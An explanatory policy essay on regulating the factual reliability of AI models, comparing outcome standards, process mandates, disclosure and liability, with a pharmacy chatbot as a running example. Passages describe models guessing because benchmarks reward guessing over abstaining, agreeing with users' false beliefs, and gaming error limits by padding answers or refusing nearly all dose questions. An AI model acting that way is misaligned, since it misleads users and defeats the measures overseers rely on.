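# Outcome Standards and Process Mandates for Regulating the Factual Reliability of AI

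## Factual errors in AI answers and the kinds of rule that address them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce falsehoods worded as fact. A government that wants fewer of these errors can write two broad kinds of rule. An outcome standard sets a result that a company must reach, such as a maximum error rate for its model, and lets the company choose how to reach it. A process mandate requires the company to take steps to prevent, find and correct errors, without limiting how many may remain. Regulators have long used both kinds of rule for other risks, from unsafe food to chemical accidents, and that experience is relevant to AI.

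A factual error is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source given for it. Researchers often call this a hallucination. Even a true statement is an error if the model cites a document that does not support it. Factual reliability is how dependably a model's statements about the world are true, including whether the model declines to answer when it does not know, which researchers call abstention.

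### Why models make factual errors

A developer first trains a language model to predict text by running a very large body of writing through it and adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the resulting system predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. It also picks up mistakes from its training text, which stops at a cutoff date.

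Mistakes in the training text are only part of the cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this kind of training creates pressure towards falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true. A model with enough examples gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, nothing else in it helps the model pick the right date out of 365.

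The proof relates how often a model writes errors to how often it fails to separate valid statements from errors. The test set is half valid statements from the training text and half random errors, sorted by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model writes errors is at least about twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, both small in cases like birthdays.) In a simpler version for facts without a pattern, the model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once are a stand-in for facts that never appear, an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. Capital cities appear many times, and models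 rarely get them wrong.

All this applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, and much of that work reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to scoring. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Because a guess can gain a point but not lose one, a model that always guesses will outscore a model with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to compare models and choose among them.

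These errors are therefore not inevitable. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though few people would want to use it. OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that a model can abstain. The number of errors that reach the public depends in part on how readily a developer lets its model decline to answer.

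Models can also get a fact wrong because they fail to recall it, even though they have stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model could supply a fact when given the original passage leading up to it, and then whether it could answer reworded and reversed questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning before the answer, however, such models failed to recall a quarter to a third of them, most often rare ones. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. The recall test was strict, since a model had to pass four versions of each question. Wikipedia is also about the likeliest text for a developer to train on, so we can infer little from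 the result about facts that appear in less common sources, such as the opening hours of a village clinic. The result does suggest that developers can remove some errors without new data.

Rarity affects models differently. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the later GPT-5.4 gave fewer facts about obscure subjects, but the share of its statements that were correct barely changed.

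### What searching for sources changes

Letting a model search the web or a document collection before it answers is the obvious remedy, and it helps. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that web search made five Qwen3 models better at spotting, locating and correcting errors, and generally helped more than reasoning alone. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models deliberately hard questions in law, medicine, research and coding. Search cut the share of wrong or unsupported claims by Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, from about 60 percent to about 30 percent.

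The errors that remain have several sources. Search can return poor or irrelevant pages, and the model can misread a good one. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model asked for the wife of Gerard I, Count of Guelders, named the wife of Gerard III, whose page the search had returned. Today's models are much stronger, but Fan and colleagues still found a similar error, in which a model cites a real and suitable source for details that the source does not contain. A reader who checks only that the source exists will miss this error. When a search finds nothing conclusive, the scoring problem returns, because a guess still scores higher on most benchmarks than an admission of ignorance.

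### Developer, deployer and user

A harmful error in an AI model's answer can start with any of three parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that builds it into its own product or service, and the user is the person asking the question.

Factual errors that originate with the developer start in training. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and received three different wrong answers. The models answered when they should have abstained or asked for context, even though nobody had misused them or set them up badly.

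A weakness that is tolerable in one use of a model can become dangerous when a deployer gives the model a new task. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. This works well, so the restaurant also lets the model answer questions about allergens. The model has not changed, but a wrong answer can now kill a customer, and the developer may never learn of the new use.

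The user's contribution to an error is harder to see. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets facts about mobile phones. They acknowledge that their definition of an error does not cover this case, because the question and answer alone do not reveal the mistake. A user can also include a false belief in the question. The model may then affirm it, because the later training that makes models helpful also makes them inclined to agree.

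A rule therefore has to name the party it binds, because a limit on the developer's error rate would not have stopped the restaurant, and no duty on the restaurant would fix the model's tendency to invent expansions for acronyms.

### Three stages at which a rule can act

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the standard way to classify such rules, by the stage of an organisation's activity at which they apply. Any organisation plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs. These outputs include the goods it sells and its effects on other people, such as pollution, injuries or, in the case of AI, false beliefs. Every regulation ultimately aims to change those effects.

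A management-based rule acts at the planning stage. It requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan against them, carry out the plan and keep records. The best-known model is the food safety system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A meat processor under HACCP goes through its production line step by step, lists what could contaminate the food and finds the points where it can control each hazard. The processor, not the government, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It then monitors those points, corrects the process when a reading breaks the limit, and documents its work for inspectors. For AI, Coglianese and Crum envisage plans that cover testing, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), with outside checks on whether the company follows them.

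A prescriptive rule applies at the acting stage and names the exact step or technology that the company must use. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. Prescriptive and management-based rules are both process mandates, since a company can obey either and still produce bad results. Coglianese and Crum think prescriptive rules are generally infeasible for general-purpose models because no regulator can foresee all the uses. Such rules are more feasible for a deployer with a single narrow use.

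An outcome standard, which most of the literature calls a performance standard, acts at the output stage. It sets the required result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The rule may target the harm itself or a proxy for it, such as a score on a safety test. Using a proxy creates a risk of gaming, because a company may improve its score without reducing the harm.

Two borderline cases cause trouble in drafting. A duty to test a model is a process mandate, but a duty to pass the test is an outcome standard, even when both use the same questions. A law stating only that AI answers "must be accurate" contains no measurable requirement, though it resembles an outcome standard. Coglianese and Crum observe that binding principles of this sort work more like liability, because a company learns what the words required only after something has gone wrong.

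Regulators commonly add two supplements. One is a disclosure duty, which requires a company to reveal either that a customer is dealing with an AI system or how well the system performs. The duty may be meant to inform the public, or to make managers examine their own figures. Coglianese and Lazer count a duty with the latter purpose as an elementary form of management-based rule. Performance disclosure shares a weakness with outcome standards, because both require someone to decide first what to measure.

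Liability holds a company responsible for harm after it has happened, so the regulator does not need to predict whether the cause will lie in the training data, the design or the deployment. However, this remedy comes late, and injured people may struggle to prove which company caused the harm. Liability can also have less influence on what companies do beforehand if they are unsure how a court will decide.

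### One aim as five rules

Suppose the aim is to stop a pharmacy chatbot from giving wrong doses. Each kind of rule turns that aim into a different obligation. The figure in the first row is only an illustration.

| Kind of rule | The aim as a rule |
|---|---|
| Outcome standard | Of the chatbot's answers that state a dose, no more than 1 in 10,000 may state a wrong one. |
| Prescriptive rule | The chatbot must copy every dose from the medicine's official label and show the customer the passage. |
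| Management-based rule | The pharmacy must work out how its chatbot could come to give a wrong dose, plan against each cause, carry out the plan and keep records for inspectors. |
| Disclosure duty | The pharmacy must tell customers that an AI model is answering and publish each quarter the share of its dosing answers that were wrong. |
| Liability rule | The pharmacy must compensate any customer whom a wrong dose from its chatbot harms. |

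A pharmacy could comply with any one of these rules without achieving its purpose. It could meet the outcome standard with a chatbot that refuses nearly every question about doses, which is safe but sends customers elsewhere. Under the prescriptive rule, the chatbot could copy the adult dose correctly for a parent who is asking about a child. Under the management-based rule, the pharmacy could write a careful plan that overlooks the main cause of error. A pharmacy with very poor figures satisfies the disclosure duty by publishing them, and the liability rule applies only after a customer is hurt.

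All five bind the pharmacy, which is the deployer. A regulator could apply some of them to the developer instead, but a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses may not know that one of those businesses is a pharmacy.

### Counting errors and locating harm

The outcome standard and the disclosure duty both depend on someone being able to count wrong doses. Doses are relatively easy to check because a label usually settles the matter. Most answers are longer and contain several claims, some of them vague, so the error rate depends on whether one counts claims or answers. If a biography makes twenty claims and one is false, the error rate is 5 percent by claims and 100 percent by answers. Checking is also slow. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, the work took around ten hours because the students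 had to understand the cited papers first. Even then, they disagreed about whether the source supported the claim in about one case in thirteen.

Even a correct count of errors would not measure how much each one matters. An invented meaning for an acronym does the reader little harm, but a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry may kill people. The harm also depends on who reads the error. An experienced lawyer should notice when a model makes up a court case, as Coglianese and Crum point out, but a prisoner who is representing himself probably will not. An average error rate does not show these differences. A pharmacy chatbot could stay within its limit of 1 wrong dose in 10,000 and still make nearly all of its mistakes on doses for infants.

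## Choosing between an outcome standard and a process mandate

A regulator can limit wrong doses only if it can count them, and it can prescribe a remedy only if it knows the remedy will work in every business the rule covers. Coglianese and Lazer based the standard method for choosing between kinds of rule on these two needs. They take the public goal as given and look for the rule that reaches it at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on research, monitoring and enforcement.

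### What the government has to find out

Gathering information takes governments time and money, so the best kind of rule depends on what they can find out easily. If they could learn everything instantly and for free, any kind of rule would work. They could write a fully detailed prescriptive rule and revise it whenever technology changed, charge each firm for exactly the harm it caused, or read every firm's safety plan and see at once whether it was good.

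Firms usually know more than the government about how to prevent harm in their own operations. For example, a meat processor knows which of its machines are hard to clean, but it may have little reason to spend money on the problem and even less reason to tell an inspector. The regulator has to use the firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill.

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to two conditions. One is how much it costs the government to measure the result. An outcome standard is practical if the government can cheaply measure the harm itself or something that closely tracks it. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector in the chimney.

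The other condition is how similar firms are, both to one another and over time. A prescriptive rule needs most firms to work in much the same way, so that one remedy suits them all, and their technology to be stable, so that the remedy does not soon go out of date.

### The four combinations

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
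| **The result is cheap to measure** | Outcome standard or prescriptive rule | Outcome standard |
| **The result is costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Plants growing beside a railway line can catch fire or block the driver's view. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US regulators and researchers, gives the example of a rule that plants must stay at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. Since one stretch of track is much like another, the regulator could also order railways to cut the plants back every few months. When both kinds of rule are possible, Coglianese and Lazer generally favour the outcome standard, because a firm may find a cheaper method than the one the regulator would have required.

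Factories differ much more than railway tracks. They burn different fuels in different equipment, and a furnace design that suits one may be useless to another. But a monitor in the chimney can continuously record emissions, so the regulator can limit them and let each factory's operator choose the equipment.

Train crashes are too rare for a regulator to judge a railway's safety by counting them, since a railway with no crashes last year may just have been lucky. But train cars are similar and engineers know a good deal about how they fail, so the US Federal Railroad Administration has set a fixed procedure for inspecting them. It also sets an outcome standard for crashworthiness, because engineers can test a car's strength without waiting for an accident. Some of the workshop's participants thought that fixed designs might be the better choice in general where the risk is high and existing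 technology works well.

Food processing is the main example of an industry where results are hard to measure and firms differ. A laboratory can test meat for bacteria, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the whole batch is safe. A regulator can't easily prescribe one remedy for every processor either. Even in an industry as narrow as fruit juice, the US Food and Drug Administration observed when it wrote its rule that no two processors had both identical premises and the same ingredients or technique. US regulators responded with HACCP, the system under which each processor finds and controls its own hazards.

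Chemical accidents present the same difficulties. There is no laboratory test for safe handling, and the US workplace rule covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to wastewater plants. Each site must analyse what could go wrong in each of its chemical processes and rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk. It must then write operating procedures and audit its compliance every three years.

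However, Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that whatever makes it hard for a regulator to measure results or prescribe remedies may also make it hard to recognise good management. An inspector who doesn't know how a juice plant should work may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. A management-based rule is worth choosing only if the government can set sensible criteria for plans and check that firms follow them.

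Coglianese and Lazer also warn that other conditions may justify a management-based rule. For example, good management might prevent more harm than any available technology, even in an industry where all the firms are alike. They advise comparing how each option would likely affect the actual problem. They also suggest applying the framework separately to parts of a problem, because some parts may be easy to measure and others not. US meat regulation does this by adding limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the general duty to plan.

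The framework is mostly a theoretical argument, and its authors say that their three cases do not fully test it. Several of the workshop's participants believed that outcome standards are usually better than fixed designs, but they also recognised that few studies had compared the two.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

The framework does not distinguish between a limit on one cause of harm and a limit on the harm as a whole. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, draws that distinction. It classifies rules by whether they address means or ends, and by whether they are narrow ("micro") or broad ("macro"). A narrow rule deals with one contributor to a problem, and a broad rule deals with the whole problem.

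This report calls a rule prescriptive if it requires a narrow means, such as installing a particular valve. A management-based rule also requires a means, but a broad one, such as running a safety management programme. Most outcome standards are narrow rules about ends, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions.

Broad rules about ends require a result without saying how to achieve it. US employers, for example, must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers, and they face penalties if they fail. Such a rule can still change what people do before any harm occurs. Cleaners put out "wet floor" signs because their employers fear liability for a fall. The committee points out, though, that firms may underestimate their liability because they don't expect an accident, or because insurance or bankruptcy would limit what they had to pay.

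The committee found the usual vocabulary confusing. Many people use "performance-based" for outcome standards, but some use it for management-based rules, which require no particular performance. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) calls the second use a mislabelling. The mislabelling could matter in negotiations over an AI law, because a company that asks for "performance-based" regulation may be asking for a law with no limit on errors.

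Limits on an AI model's factual errors would have to be narrow, with separate figures for separate uses, rather than a single limit on its average error rate across everything people ask it. US car regulation uses both narrow and broad rules. Hundreds of narrow standards cover lights, brakes and other features that affect crashes. For fuel use, the regulator sets one broad target, an average for all the cars that a manufacturer sells. An average makes sense for fuel because a gallon saved in one car is worth as much as a gallon saved in another. It does not make sense for factual errors, because ten correct acronyms do not make up for one wrong dose.

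### What happens to the part nobody measures

A regulator can often measure one part of a result easily and another part hardly at all. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on how employers should pay workers who have more than one task. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

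In the simplest version of their model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker already puts some effort into both, from habit or interest. The employer then offers a bonus for each unit of measured work. If the two tasks compete for the worker's time and energy, each extra unit of measured work displaces some of the other kind. When the measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit is

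α = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured unit displaces. Suppose that B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If each extra measured unit displaces half a unit of the other work, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces one and a quarter units, the best bonus is zero. The employer should then pay a flat wage, even though it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

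A fine for exceeding an error limit works much like the bonus. The measured task is avoiding errors on the regulator's test questions, while the unmeasured tasks include being accurate on subjects outside the test and giving useful answers. In an extreme case, a pharmacy chatbot could meet its limit by refusing nearly every question about doses.

The argument depends on the tasks competing, and sometimes they don't. A developer that improves its model's web search will probably reduce errors on tested and untested subjects alike. In that case d is negative in the formula, and the employer should offer a bigger bonus than it would for the measured task alone. The argument is also much stronger against a fixed list of questions that a developer can train on than against questions the regulator draws at random from real use, which leave less unmeasured.

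The argument does not favour process mandates as such either. Inspectors can count a company's risk assessments more easily than they can judge the thought behind them, so a company under a management-based rule may put its effort into paperwork.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to another. The first worker can then have a strong bonus, because they have no unmeasured tasks to neglect. A regulator could similarly set an outcome standard for the deployer of a dosing tool and a management-based rule for the developer of the underlying model.

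### Whether AI is too varied for fixed rules

Within the framework, Coglianese and Crum group general-purpose models with food processing and chemical plants, where results are hard to measure and no single remedy suits everyone. They object to prescriptive rules because AI varies in several ways. People use models for an almost unlimited range of purposes. Models differ in design, and even those with the same design differ in training and data. A developer may be unable to reproduce its own model exactly.

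Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that regulation works by generalising, so a regulator needs a fairly stable class of products with problems whose causes it understands. Otherwise, a sensible-looking rule can miss its target. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models, which can still discriminate by learning from postal codes that correlate with race.

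Differences in how models are designed and trained are an obstacle to rules about a model's internals, such as a required architecture. They matter much less to a rule about what the user sees, because a pharmacy, for example, can show the passage from the official label whichever model it uses. They do not prevent an outcome standard, just as differences between furnaces do not prevent a limit on emissions.

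The variety of uses is a more serious problem, since nobody can list in advance all the errors that might matter. But this mainly affects rules for developers, because a deployer knows what it uses the model for.

Developers may also be more alike than the argument suggests. Most language models share the causes of error that Kalai and colleagues identified, so one remedy might suit many developers. Their methods, however, have been less stable. Web search and reasoning before answering have both changed how models arrive at facts, and a 2022 rule on the quality of training text would have covered neither.

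The case against prescriptive rules would fail, then, wherever a remedy works across many models and stays useful as they change. Coglianese and Crum accept that such remedies exist, and suggest that a rule might require a chatbot to give crisis line information when a user asks how to harm themselves. They would add rules like this to a general duty to manage risks, which would still have to deal with unforeseen problems. The National Academies found that regulators in other industries tend to combine management-based safety rules with narrow rules on particular sources of risk.

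### Whether anyone can check the answers

Coglianese and Crum object that an outcome standard would require a regulator to specify every problem in advance and then find a way to test for it. With a general-purpose model, they argue, the outputs that matter may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

They make an exception for narrow uses. A hospital might use a general-purpose model only to give medical advice based on a patient's details, and a law firm might use one only to check citations. A regulator can then define failure and test for it. The same holds when AI is part of a larger product. A car's braking system should pass the ordinary brake test whether or not it contains AI.

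*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is far more optimistic about checking. It argues that society could hold AI to stricter standards of truth than it holds people, partly because checking AI might cost much less. A regulator can monitor a model more closely than it can monitor a person and automate much of the evaluation. People may also object less to strict rules for AI, since few would defend an AI system's right to lie.

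They propose an outcome standard that judges whether each individual statement is true. They considered banning harmful falsehoods but thought the ban would be too expensive to enforce, because someone would have to trace the effects of each statement. They also considered requiring models to say only what they believe, but regulators would then have to decide what counts as a model's belief, and the rule could reward developers for models that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods.

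Since no system can be right every time, the standard would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Adjudication bodies would judge statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. The rules could come from government or industry.

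Whether checking is easy or practically impossible may depend on the kind of question. A pharmacist can check a dose against a label in seconds, but Fan and colleagues found that checking answers to research questions takes far longer. Evans and colleagues' case depends on automated graders doing this harder work reliably. If they can, much of Coglianese and Crum's objection no longer applies, because a regulator could estimate a model's error rate from a random sample of its answers without monitoring every conversation.

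Even if grading required few resources, the regulator would still have to decide which errors matter. Evans and colleagues avoid this question by initially leaving harm out of the standard, so an invented acronym counts the same as a wrong load limit for an elevator. They say that later standards might consider harm, but this would bring back the drawbacks that led them to leave it out.

Their definition of negligence also ties the standard to what models can currently do. The workshop on outcome standards distinguished between limits based on an acceptable level of risk and limits based on what known technology can achieve. The negligence standard is the second kind, so it becomes stricter as models improve, without a new law. But an error that every current model would make is not negligent, however dangerous it is. For drug doses, a regulator would probably want to base the limit on acceptable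 risk.

Negligence would be hard to judge when a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common. The model might have recognised its error by reasoning before it answered, but that takes time and money. An adjudicator would have to decide how much of each the developer was obliged to spend on a casual question.

### Who decides what is true

Every outcome standard for factual errors needs someone to decide which answers are wrong. Evans and colleagues consider this a serious danger because a government could take over the adjudicating body and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even an honest body could entrench today's mistakes by treating its earlier rulings as settled. Evans and colleagues therefore want the rules to forbid only egregious untruths and let models propose unusual theories, and want adjudicators to rely less on precedent.

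Those safeguards work only if the body stays independent. A regulator can give outsiders less reason to try to influence it by keeping to questions with a recognised reference, such as a medicine's label or the text of a statute. They would have much more reason to try to influence a body that ruled on the causes of a recession.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, reject a single arbiter. They worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", their term for confident answers that are slightly wrong, oversimplified or one-sided. One such answer may do no visible harm, but they argue that millions of them over years could degrade science, education and the stock of facts that citizens of a democracy share.

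They found few duties in EU law that would prevent this. Most legal duties to tell the truth apply to particular professions, sectors or state institutions. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but that doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is correct.

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty for developers and for companies that build products on their models. Both would have to take steps to align their models with the truth and draw on diverse and representative sources. They would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they did so, and involve local people in decisions about contentious topics. Although this is a duty to tell the truth, it is a process mandate because it regulates how a company investigates and justifies what its model says and sets no maximum error rate.

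This fits the framework well if the harm is too gradual and diffuse to measure, but then nobody could tell whether the duty was reducing the harm. Wachter and colleagues compare careless speech to environmental damage, which is also slow and hard to trace to individual victims. Environmental regulators often measure the pollutant instead of the illness. If trained reviewers could agree on which answers were misleadingly simple, a regulator could likewise count those answers, and the main reason for relying on procedure would disappear.

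The duty also assumes that a wider range of sources makes a model's answers more accurate. That is plausible for a question about the causes of a war, where a model that repeats the most common view may leave out important evidence, but less plausible for a question about a child's dose of paracetamol, where a single official source is better than a variety of others.

Wachter and colleagues also argue that eliminating all falsehoods before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge. That claim is too strong for outright errors, since a model can avoid them by declining to answer. But declining to answer does less to prevent one-sidedness, because a model can leave out one side of an issue without stating anything false.

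### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a matter of timing. It focuses on the overall safety of the most capable general-purpose models more than on factual errors. It recommends that governments begin mostly with broad principles, such as requiring that these systems be safe and secure, though some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and outside parties would closely oversee how developers apply the principles while the government urgently built up its expertise. The law would probably become more specific as everyone learned what worked.

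Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know what it should require.

In 2025, Coglianese and Crum cited this proposal when they compared binding principles to liability. They point to AI legislation in Brazil under which, one commentator concluded, any company that infringes a list of general principles could be fined. Schuett and colleagues would presumably answer that under the close oversight they recommend, a supervisor can tell a company what is expected before anything goes wrong. That answer works only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to give this guidance, because otherwise companies have to interpret the principles for themselves.

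Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and say that a government that rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. These assumptions are less true of factual errors than of many other AI risks. Researchers can largely explain why models make factual errors, and evidence already supports some remedies, such as searching for sources.

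Schuett and colleagues also assume that the regulator has limited expertise and is better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That may be true of a new AI agency regulating a leading developer. But a medicines regulator knows far more about doses than an AI developer does, and it already approves the drug labels that a chatbot would have to follow.

They also assume that developers are the best people to invent new safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. Both assumptions seem reasonable for factual errors. Customers dislike wrong answers, which gives developers some reason to reduce them, but benchmarks still reward guessing. This supports letting developers choose their methods, but only if someone checks the results.

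Their last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. A large developer can hire lawyers to study a principle and engineers to act on it, but many deployers cannot. Participants in the workshop on outcome standards similarly said that some small firms would prefer clear instructions to the cost of working out their own solution. A village pharmacy, for example, would probably find a rule specifying which label to copy more useful than a principle that its chatbot should be reliable.

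## Defining and measuring a model's error rate

Before anyone can measure a model's error rate, the regulator has to decide what counts as an error and what total to divide the errors by. These decisions can change the same model's error rate several times over, so a law that limits the rate should define both or name the body that will.

### Counting answers or claims

Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of its answers had at least one major error. These figures are compatible because an answer that makes seven or eight claims, each with a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, has about a 6 percent chance of containing an error. The model would have met a rule allowing errors in 1 percent of claims but broken one allowing errors in 5 percent of answers.

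A limit on the share of a chatbot's claims that are wrong can reward padding, because surrounding a wrong dose with obvious truths lowers the error rate without correcting the dose. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, has a similar problem because longer answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the version of the test for clinicians, an answer loses about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

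A limit on the share of answers that contain an error has the opposite fault. It penalizes thorough answers, which have more chances to go wrong than brief ones. It suits questions that depend on a single fact, such as a dose. For long documents, a limit on the share of claims that are false makes more sense, provided that the rule counts only claims that matter to the reader's question.

### Checking against the world or against a source

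A grader can compare an answer with the facts or with the documents the model was given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls a conflict with verifiable facts a factuality error, and a conflict with the supplied text or instructions a faithfulness error. A pharmacy chatbot that accurately copies an outdated dose from a withdrawn leaflet makes only a factuality error. If it ignores the leaflet and gives the current dose from memory, it makes a faithfulness error even though the dose is correct.

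The definition of an error can greatly change the measured error rate. The New York Times commissioned Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Oumi found that about 91 percent of the overviews it could assess in early 2026 contained the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. The error rate was therefore about 9 percent if only wrong answers count as errors, and 61 percent if answers with any unsupported claim also count. About a third of the individual claims lacked support.

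An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi also had to assume that Google's model used only the cited passages and the titles and addresses of their pages, though it may have read more. The 61 percent therefore includes some accurate statements with poor citations. A poor citation makes a statement harder to check, which is a different harm from a false statement, so a regulator would do better to set separate limits for unsupported and false claims. Support from the source matters most for a tool that summarises patient records, while truth matters most for a chatbot that answers general questions.

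### Disputed, outdated and misleading answers

Graders usually compare answers with a key, and the key can be wrong or incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that an exact-match test will fail a correct answer if its wording isn't in the key. A rule that treats every mismatch as an error would penalize a model for writing "acetaminophen" where the key has "paracetamol". Developers should be able to see the key and challenge it, at least after the test.

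An answer key also needs a date. If a regulator changes the recommended dose on Monday, an answer that was right on Sunday is now wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. The simplest rule is to judge an answer against the reference in force on the day the model gave it. If a model relies on memory, the deployer can connect it to the current label without waiting for the developer to retrain it. A short grace period would cover the time needed to connect it.

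When experts disagree, a grader can still check some things, such as whether a named scientist holds the view that the model attributes to her, but the error rate must not depend on whether she is right. Regulators should publish how many questions they exclude for this reason, since a broad definition of "disputed" would remove many real errors from the count.

Error is harder to define when an answer misleads without stating a falsehood. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, offers a definition for software used in fields such as clinical research. It covers any output that contradicts authoritative sources or omits critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary for the task. An incomplete list of the documents a trial needs would count as an error even if every item on it belonged there. The definition works because the task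 is narrow enough for experts to agree on what is necessary, which they could not do for an answer about the causes of a war.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) defines hallucination much more broadly. Its table of hallucinations includes invented sources and contradictions, but also flattery, a subservient tone, oversimplification and "consensus illusion", in which a model presents one view as if everyone shared it. All of these may deserve regulators' attention, but the table would be unworkable as a legal definition of error because two graders will often disagree about whether an answer is too simple or too deferential.

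A workable definition for the pharmacy could be quite short:

- An answer is an error if it states a dose that differs from the official label in force on that day, or leaves out a warning that the label attaches to the dose.
- An answer that gives no dose is an abstention, and the pharmacy counts it separately.

This leaves out many cases, such as a parent who asks about a child and receives a correct adult dose. The drafter could require the dose to be correct for the patient described in the question. Each such requirement makes the error count reflect harm more closely but slows the grading.

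### Whether accuracy creates unwarranted trust

Li and colleagues also argue that pressing for accuracy can make matters worse, an effect they call the accuracy paradox. As a model makes fewer mistakes, people come to assume that each answer is reliable and stop checking, so the remaining errors do more damage. Li and colleagues suggest that even one or two wrong answers in a thousand cause serious difficulty in law or medicine, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong.

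Part of the argument is that the number of errors users miss depends on both how many the model makes and what share users catch. For example, if a model gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and users catch 80 percent of the errors, they miss 2. If the developer halves the errors to 5, but users check less carefully and catch only 40 percent, they miss 3 and are worse off, as Li and colleagues predict.

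But if the developer cuts the errors to 1 in 100, at most 1 can get through, even if users stop checking. A tenfold reduction in errors can increase the number that go uncaught only if users were previously catching more than nine in ten. Lawyers who look up every case before they cite it might catch that many, but people who glance at a summary above their search results are very unlikely to. The paradox is therefore a danger mainly where improvements are modest and users are careful. It could also arise if people began to trust the model with more serious decisions, which this arithmetic leaves out.

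The experiments that Li and colleagues describe give only indirect support, because they concern tone and persuasion more than accuracy. In one, GPT-4 out-argued human persuaders in 64 percent of cases when it could tailor its arguments to the person. That is a reason to worry about persuasive models, but it does not show that more accurate models are more dangerous. Li and colleagues also treat accuracy partly as success in predicting the next word, which no sensible legal limit would measure. They want developers to add other safeguards, such as showing users how uncertain an answer is, without stopping work on accuracy.

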